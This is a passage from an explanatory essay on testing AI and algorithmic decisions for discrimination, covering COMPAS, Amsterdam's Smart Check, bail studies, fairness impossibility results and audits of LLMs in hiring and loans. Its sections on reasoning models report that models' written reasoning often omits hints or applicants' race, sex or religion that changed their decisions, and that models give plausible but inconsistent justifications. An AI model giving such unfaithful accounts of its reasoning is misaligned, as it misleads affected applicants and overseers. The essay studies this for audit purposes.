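Finding an incoherent pair can take a long search. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records, then replaced applicants' age, employment, sex and marital status, and foreigner status with those of other applicants. Swapping all of these changed 4.25 percent of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 percent. At those rates, a tester needs about 107 attempts for a 99 percent chance of finding an incoherent pair by swapping everything, and about 1,700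 by swapping only sex and marital status. The company may also limit how many queries each user can send. Scores reveal more than yes-or-no decisions, so CK could learn more from the 25 profiles that the expert in CK's case wanted than from 25 yes-or-no decisions.

### Reasoning written by a language model

Many LLMs write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. To test whether these steps leave out something that affected the answer, researchers often add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the steps mention it.

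Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's suggested answer could sway models without appearing in their reasoning (recounted in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent of the time.

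Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and also varied with the hint. The reasoning acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation 79.4 percent of the time, but a Stanford professor's opinion only 53.9 percent.

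Part of the improvement on Anthropic's figures is an artefact of Young's more explicit hints. The average also depends on how the cases are judged, and a second procedure put it at 82.6 percent for the same cases. Users may see less than these figures suggest. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An applicant who receives only the final answer could therefore get an unfaithful explanation while the company's logs contain the real reason.

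Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests without them. Models trained to reason at length were unfaithful less often, but still sometimes were.

### Hiring decisions that depend on a name

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave LLMs about 110 real résumés from IT workers, varying the details that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, interview rates were nearly equal across groups. When the prompts also named a real employer and described its culture, or asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared.

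Keyword searches and a review by another LLM found no mention of race or sex in the written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks then examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason, on the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had reversed the decision. They again found no mention of either. If the reasoning had mentioned race or sex in even 5 percent of such cases, the chance of finding no mention in 63 would have been about 4 percent.

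*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests of faithfulness for ignoring that an LLM's answers vary between runs. Some of the 63 reversals may have been chance, in which case race and sex were rightly left out of the reasoning. But chance reversals should favour each group about equally, so they are a poor explanation for the gap of 10 to 11 points in this part of the experiment.

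Karvonen and Marks also looked for the cause inside the models. An LLM represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, that tracks race. They then edited each list, *v*, while the model was working:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* measures how far the list lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about Black people averaged 2 and texts about white people averaged 6, the edit would set every candidate's value to 4. Together with a similar edit for sex, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four of the open models tested. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by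 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Changing the models' representations of race and sex shrank the gaps, which is good evidence that those representations affected the decisions. But the researchers needed access to the models' internals and knew which factors to look for.

In a follow-up, *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM suggest the factors to examine. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and counted decision reversals in each direction to separate real effects from chance. They flagged a factor if it shifted decisions but was cited in the reasoning for no more than 30 percent of the reversed cases. In hiring, they found gaps of about 3 to 5 points by race or sex that met this criterion. In loans, they also found effects of English proficiency and formal writing.

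Two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of all the loan decisions that this change reversed. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) likewise found that when models reached opposite answers to a question, their step-by-step reasoning usually stayed much the same.

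Reasoning that mentions a factor can still misdescribe its role. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models did, but in loan cases it did so only to call them irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as citing the factor, so their method could miss a model that calls race irrelevant but is still influenced by it. Companies have since released newer models, and the variation in Young's results suggests that each needs its own test.

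### Why a model can pass direct questions about prejudice

A company that checks its model for prejudice by asking it about different groups can miss biases, because safety training teaches LLMs to refuse many such questions and fairness tests often count a refusal as an unbiased answer. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models questions such as which of ten nationalities was most likely to excel as a healthcare scammer. One Llama 2 model gave a usable answer to only 18 percent of the questions, but this rose to 99 percent when the researchers suppressed its refusals.

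Many of the resulting answers followed stereotypes. Given ten options, a Llama 3.1 model chose Black people as likely reoffenders more than half the time, 460 percent more often than an even spread would produce. Training had taught the models to refuse the question but had not removed the association. Reviewing an ordinary résumé involves no such question to refuse, so a model can pass the fairness test and still be influenced by an applicant's name.

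However, a model forced to choose the most likely scammer from ten nationalities has to single one out, and associating a nationality with scams is different from making a decision about a person. The hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black and female candidates, which one would not have predicted from the stereotypes. A company that wants to learn how a model treats job applicants therefore has to test it on job applications.

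### What partly faithful reasons can show

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that most tests look for failures and overlook what explanations get right. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decide cases such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit, and explain each decision. Other LLMs then predicted what the model would decide in a similar case that differed in one or two facts. They did this with and without the explanation, and the researchers calculated how much it helped:

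gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation would have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which counts as a gain of 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about how that model decides.

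Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results are compatible with the hiring experiments. Suppose a name decides 4 percent of job applications. Someone who never thinks about names can still predict the other 96 percent, so an explanation that omits race can help people predict most decisions without helping them detect discrimination. Mayne and colleagues found that sex and race were not especially linked to misleading explanations when models predicted people's incomes, but an average over many cases could hide an effect this small.

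The less often a model's reasoning mentions a factor that decided the case, the less an investigator can infer from the factor's absence. Suppose a forbidden factor decides 10 percent of cases and appears in the reasoning only in those cases. If it appears in 90 percent of them, its absence lowers the chance that it decided a given case from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If it appears in only 40 percent, its absence lowers the chance to about 6 percent. If it never appears, as in the hiring experiment, its absence is no evidence either way. A mention is much more informative. If the reasoning behind a rejection describes the applicant as too old, the investigator has a good reason to test for age discrimination.

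Reading a model's internals does not yet solve this problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Descriptions from three tools that put a model's internal numbers into words did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Such a tool might show that a model had registered an applicant's sex, but not whether the applicant's sex affected the decision.

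Investigators therefore still have to change the file and run it again, and they can use the written reasons to choose what to change first. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes whatever was given as the decisive reason and checks whether the decision changes too. If that reason is a lack of experience, investigators can add experience to the file. To find a reason that the model left out, they have to think of it themselves or have another model suggest it, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

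## Whether there is a neutral standard of fairness to check against

Judging how a system's mistakes fall on different groups requires a measure of fairness, and people who choose different measures can disagree about identical records. Rerunning a person's file under a different name cannot settle these disputes.

### The dispute over COMPAS

This happened with COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict re-arrest, which does not take race as an input. In 2016 ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County and looked up which defendants were arrested again within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a flag. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

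| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of the Black defendants and 23 percent of the white ones, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and has since been renamed Equivant, looked at the defendants whom COMPAS had flagged. Of these, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white ones had a new arrest, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias, though each side was right by its own measure.

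Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of the gap that ProPublica found. Chouldechova (2017) reports in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that, among people who were not arrested again, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

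The data were also imperfect. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a mistake in how ProPublica put together its two-year records, so the percentages are approximate. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, both sides' measures could be misleading. Better data would not have ended the dispute, though, because the two measures conflict mathematically.

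### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a system works equally well on two groups of 1,000 people, in the sense that in each group it flags 60 percent of those who will be arrested again, and 60 percent of its flags are right. In group A, 500 people will be arrested again, and the system flags 300 of them. Since those 300 are 60 percent of its flags, it must flag 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are 40 percent of the 500 people in A who will not be arrested again.

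In group B, only 200 of the 1,000 people will be arrested again. The system flags 200 people, including 120 of those who will be arrested again. The other 80 flags are wrong, and they fall on 10 percent of the 800 people who will not be arrested again. Someone who will not be arrested again is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in A as in B, although the flags are equally reliable in both groups and the system catches the same share of those who will be arrested again.

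Chouldechova puts this in general terms. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted property. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom the system flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right. In a group of *N* people, the system correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who lack the property, so

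FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If a classifier has a positive predictive value and a true positive rate of 0.6 for two groups, its false positive rate is 0.4 (1 × 0.667 × 0.6) for a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.1 (0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6) for a group with a base rate of 0.2.

If a system that gives yes-or-no flags has equal PPV and equal TPR for two groups, its false positive rates must differ unless the groups have equal base rates or no flag is ever wrong. When no flag is wrong, PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero, even if the system misses many people. This second exception is therefore slightly wider than perfect prediction, which is the one people usually give.

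In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Even if COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, its false positive rate would have been 38 percent for Black defendants, compared with 23 percent for white defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was 45 percent, because COMPAS was also more likely to flag them. It flagged 72 percent of Black defendants who had a new arrest, compared with 52 percent of white defendants who did.

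Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70 percent really have the property, in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in each group.
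- Balance for the negative class: people who lack it also get the same average score in each group.

Calibration makes the average score in a group equal its base rate, which would be 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Suppose people who will have a new arrest average 0.6 in both groups. Everyone else must then average 0.4 in A (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5) but 0.1 in B (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2). The averages for everyone else differ whatever number replaces 0.6, unless it is 1, in which case everyone else must score zero and prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold, for instance when everyone gets the same score, though such a score can't distinguish between people.

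Neither result shows that COMPAS was fair or that ProPublica was wrong to object. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend giving up any particular condition. Their proof applies to scores however they were produced, including by people. A judge who estimated each defendant's risk without prejudice would face the same conflict, so replacing COMPAS with judges would not avoid it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

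Amsterdam had to choose between such measures for Smart Check, a model it began to design in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers there read the applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworkers' first selection, send fewer people to investigators and find more errors among them.

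Amsterdam had reason to be careful with Smart Check, its welfare fraud algorithm. The national government had used an algorithm in a childcare benefits scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Smart Check was unusually open by comparison. The city chose a type of model people can read, with 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. When the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for code and documents, the city complied immediately, according to the newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

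The city decided to equalise what it called the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that needless investigations hurt people and that each group should carry the same burden of them. It rejected another candidate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

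| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure and by the false positive rate. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so by that measure it was biased against the Dutch. As with COMPAS, the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people, so these rates are better read as describing the city's test data than Amsterdam's welfare applicants.

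The city's measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of applicants with nothing to investigate who are flagged. If the city had cut the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.70 percent, it would have matched the Dutch share. But a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so the model would still have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones.

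The first model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few builders of such systems do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Although the model had learned from 3,400 past investigations, it did not simply reproduce the caseworkers' pattern.

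### Reweighting and the pilot

The city's data scientists tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training records, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the records had deserved investigation. If each of those 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, the model is trained on the equivalent of 50 applicants who deserved investigation and 50 who didn't. The city gave less weight to the cases that deserved investigation among non-Western applicants and more weight to those among Western applicants.

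Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the city's existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the model's bias against full-time parents had grown. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often flags were wrong had also grown, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable and fewer mistakes made them more reliable still.

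In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of the first model's. Smart Check also sent more people to investigators, although the city had meant it to send fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the people who needed investigating.

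The 22 percent gap is stronger evidence of bias if it comes from a larger number of people. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the numbers were 240 and 293, chance would be a poor explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and wanted about another year to test it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the responsible city official, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

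Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. That mistake would have been easy to fix, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city found the reversal by counting the people whom the model had wrongly flagged, not by reading the model.

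Ending the pilot returned the selection to caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". Nobody can say whether the caseworkers or the final model were more biased, because the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot and the city could no longer compare the two.

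### What welfare recipients objected to

The city had consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) says that the council "provided valuable input", and the council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

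Equal error rates would not have answered the council's objection. Until 2007 the welfare department made home visits to every applicant. That policy had a false positive rate of 100 percent for men, women, migrants and the Dutch alike, so it was equal by that measure and as intrusive as it could be. Fairness measures compare how a burden falls on different groups, but the council doubted that the burden was justified at all. The council did not prefer the caseworkers either. Council member Anke van der Vliet said it had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

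Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that even if reweighting made the model fair to migrants overall, it might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and this would be hard to detect. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. That would have changed which mistakes mattered, since wrongly picking out someone who was not entitled would mostly waste an official's time.

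### How much conflict is unavoidable

The impossibility results rule out equality on all fairness measures at once, but a system far from that limit can still improve on every measure. Lighthouse Reports makes a common mistake about these results when it compares choosing between measures to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias" by another.

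Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for benefits, and 500 files in group A and 400 in group B contain a serious error. The city has poor records on B, so the model performs badly there until the city obtains better ones:

| | Group A | Group B, poor records | Group B, better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 200 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 240 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 50% | 75% |
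| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 45% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% | 27% |

Better records shrink the gap between the groups on all three measures, and nobody in group A is worse off. The base rates still differ, so the gaps cannot all be zero, but none is above 5 percentage points.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that this is often good enough, because people who use such systems seldom need exact equality. They calculated which combinations of error rates are arithmetically possible if each measure may differ by up to 5 points between the groups, and found many when the base rates were less than 20 points apart. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-equality on their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but that restriction becomes severe only when the permitted differences are very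 small.

Bell and colleagues also looked for such combinations in five real datasets. In Ukrainian school-leaving exams, the base rates for one mathematics outcome were 40 percent among rural pupils and 28 percent among urban ones. A selection that was roughly fair by all three measures existed whether it covered 5 percent of pupils or 90 percent. For German, the base rates were 27 and 9 percent, and no selection was roughly fair by all three measures. These searches used the pupils' actual results, so they don't show that a model could find a fair selection before the exam. De Zwart's worry about smaller groups also applies, because Bell and colleagues prove that dividing people by both race and sex produces differences in base rates at least as large as dividing them by either alone, which usually leaves fewer selections that are fair to everyone.

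The base rates in Broward County were about 12 points apart, which did not make a 21-point gap between the false positive rates mathematically inevitable. But Chouldechova calculated that if flags had to stay equally reliable for both races, COMPAS could match the white false positive rate only by failing to flag about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. Letting the reliability of flags differ slightly, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, makes the gap much easier to close. Whether courts should use a separate threshold for each race is also a legal and moral question.

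### Whether one measure is the right one

The impossibility results raise a difficulty that the sceptical argument did not mention. Even an unbiased person would have to choose between the measures of fairness, because they could count every error correctly and still not know which error rates should be equal across groups. Some philosophers think that one measure is morally right, which would remove the difficulty.

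Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains. Without calibration, a score of 0.7 could mean a 70 percent risk for one group and 50 percent for another, so the same score would be different evidence depending on someone's group. To show that unequal error rates can be harmless, Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it. Suppose half the coins in room A have an 80 percent chance and half have a 20 percent chance, while in room B one in five has an 80 percent chance and the rest have 20 percent. A system predicts heads for the 80 percent coins and tails for the others, which is the best anyone could do. It will wrongly predict heads for 20 percent of the people in room A whose coins land tails, compared with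 6 percent in room B, but it is hard to see how this is unfair to anybody in room A.

Hedden's example is convincing about coins because everyone accepts the printed number, but real defendants have no such number. In Broward County and Amsterdam, people also disagreed about whether the records gave the right one. Lazar and Stone think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable harm to others. Grant points out that a poor person who would repay a loan often has few ways to show it, since a poor neighbourhood counts against everyone who lives there. Hu adds that a score calibrated for Black and white people will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people unless it is perfectly accurate.

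Another reply is that different decisions need different measures of fairness. If a court uses COMPAS to decide whom to keep in jail, false positives keep people there needlessly, so it matters a great deal if they fall mostly on Black defendants. If the same score decided who got help finding work, false positives would bring extra help, and the people with reason to complain would be those the score missed. A judge who reads a score as a probability needs it to be calibrated. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, the judge has a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. In hiring, US guidance compares selection rates, which would make little sense for predicting crime.

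This narrows the choice considerably but doesn't always settle it. In Amsterdam, the harm of needless investigations was a good reason to look at wrong flags, but it left open whether to divide them by everyone in a group or only by those with nothing to investigate. The first measure, which the city used, showed equal burdens across groups, while the second, the false positive rate, showed unequal risks for honest applicants. Someone who cares about migrants' standing as a group might prefer the first, and someone who cares about each honest applicant might prefer the second. Inspecting the model further would not show that either of them is mistaken.

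A sensible measure of fairness can also cause harm when designers make it their objective. *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, a 2018 ICML tutorial, warns that nearly all the prominent definitions of fairness can have serious adverse consequences when used this way. Amsterdam could have equalised its measure by raising the share of Dutch applicants it wrongly flagged from 13.70 to 17.68 percent. The model would then have passed the city's test without wrongly flagging any fewer migrants. Whoever chooses a measure therefore also has to say which ways of meeting it are acceptable.

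If choosing a measure of fairness is a value judgement, it can at least be made publicly, like a city's choice of a speed limit. Amsterdam went some way towards this. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that the city wrote its own *Fairness Handbook* in 2022. The city also committed to one measure for Smart Check, so others could check whether it had met that measure and work out what it had left unequal, as Lighthouse Reports did. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, and people began arguing about which errors mattered only after courts had started using the scores.

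But the public can see a choice without having a say in it. Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, told the reporters that the council was "being informed" when it could have voted. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured questions such as what bias is and when profiling is justified, which are "where politics comes in, or ethics". The Participation Council had answered the question about profiling a year earlier, and the city went ahead anyway.

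## Whether machines discriminate more or less than the people they replace

Amsterdam ended its pilot without learning whether Smart Check or its caseworkers were more biased. A fair comparison needs human and machine decisions on the same cases, or on cases that differ only by chance. It also needs a way to handle missing outcomes, because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

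### Judges and algorithms in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied this problem in bail decisions, using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and let an algorithm jail the ten it rates riskiest. The algorithm and the strict judge then each leave 80 people free, and if the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, it chose better than the strict judge.

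In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, and such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. This shows what designers could achieve if they wanted to, but not how much an algorithm discriminates when they build it only to predict.

The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull measured discrimination by both judges and algorithms in New York City. They defined discrimination as releasing white defendants more often than Black defendants who pose the same risk of missing court or getting arrested again. To apply this definition, they needed the average risk among all defendants of each race, including those whom judges had jailed.

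Each judge sees a similar mix of people, so a judge who released everybody would reveal that average. No judge releases everybody, so the economists extrapolated from the trend across judges. Suppose 24 percent of released defendants get into trouble under judges who release 70 percent, 27 percent under judges who release 80 percent, and 30 percent under judges who release 90 percent. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everybody gives 33 percent. The actual estimates were 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

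For the judges, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained between defendants of equal risk. For algorithms, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a model on criminal records and current charges, without race, and set it to release 73 percent of defendants, as the judges had. They also tried a simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk assessment tool. The gaps, in percentage points in favour of white defendants, were:

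| Who decides | All defendants | Defendants of equal risk |
|---|---|---|
| New York judges | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Machine learning model | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Simpler model | 9.1 | 6.7 |

The machine learning model discriminated nearly twice as much as the judges by the same measure, in the same courts and at the same release rate. Police bias in arrests could distort all three rows, but it wouldn't obviously favour the judges.

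At this release rate, the model's gap came mostly from defendants who would have got into trouble if released. The economists' estimates imply that it would release about 65 percent of the white defendants in that group and 49 percent of the Black defendants. Among people who would have stayed out of trouble, it would release about 85 percent of white defendants and 83 percent of Black defendants. Someone who cares only about jailing people who would have stayed out of trouble might find the 7.9-point gap less alarming than it first looks.

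The gap was also avoidable. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) measured how the model's inputs differed between white and Black defendants with the same outcomes, and removed those differences. By their measure, the new algorithms no longer discriminated, and they predicted more accurately because they also corrected for the missing outcomes.

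The judges' gap was avoidable too, at least in a simulation. Setting release quotas by race for every judge essentially eliminated it, and setting them for only the most discriminatory judges cut it by 36 percent. But persuading judges to accept quotas would be much harder for a court than replacing a model, which it can do in a day.

### The human baseline in hiring

A correspondence test avoids the problem of missing outcomes by making the applicants equally qualified. But like rerunning a model with one fact changed, it misses unequal results that come from applying the same rule to everyone.

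Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest such test of American employers, described in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US companies and randomly varied the applicants' characteristics. A distinctively Black name made employers 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact the applicant.

The racial gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about one company in six has a gap above 4 points, and roughly one in seven has no gap or favours Black names. Men and women heard back about equally often on average, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. A machine with a racial gap of one point would therefore be better than current hiring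 at many of these companies and worse at others.

### Fourteen language models take the same test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with LLMs in place of recruiters. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, chosen to resemble those companies' jobs, and made up four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

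GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the same as the human gap. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

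Every newer model had a smaller racial gap than the average large employer, except Llama-3.1-8B, whose gap was 3.01 points. The average employer had no significant gap between men and women, but ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, and Claude 3 Haiku did so by 5.80 points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training first overcorrected the models' old bias and then brought it closer to zero. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, favouring white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showing no clear gap in 2026. Anthropic's models don't fit it, since Claude 3 Haiku had no clear racial gap and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black names by 0.70 points. The audit includes only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a general trend is thin. Its newest model dates from April 2026.

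An average gap can also hide how often a name affects the decision. A different name changed Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. About 2,180 of those changes favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 the white one, so most of them cancelled out in the average. Even the steadiest of the newer models changed its decision in 547 pairs. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with race, since any two names differ in other ways too, but an applicant who lost an interview over a name was still treated arbitrarily.

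Comparing gaps in percentage points can also mislead, because a machine and an employer with equal gaps can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how selective each is. Gao and colleagues recount an older experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which applicants with white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black names. The gap was only about 3.2 points, because few applicants of either race heard back. If 6.5 percent of Black applicants and 9.7 percent of white applicants get a call, the impact ratio is 0.67, well below the warning level of 0.8. If a model accepts 77 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants, the gap in points is about the same, but the ratio is 0.96.

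### Why other audits disagree

Findings differ partly because researchers ask the models different questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models the same résumés under different names and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Overall, women were 14 percent more likely than men to get the job, and the models generally rated them as more qualified. Most of the models still offered women less money, though the gap across all industries was less than 3 cents on the dollar.

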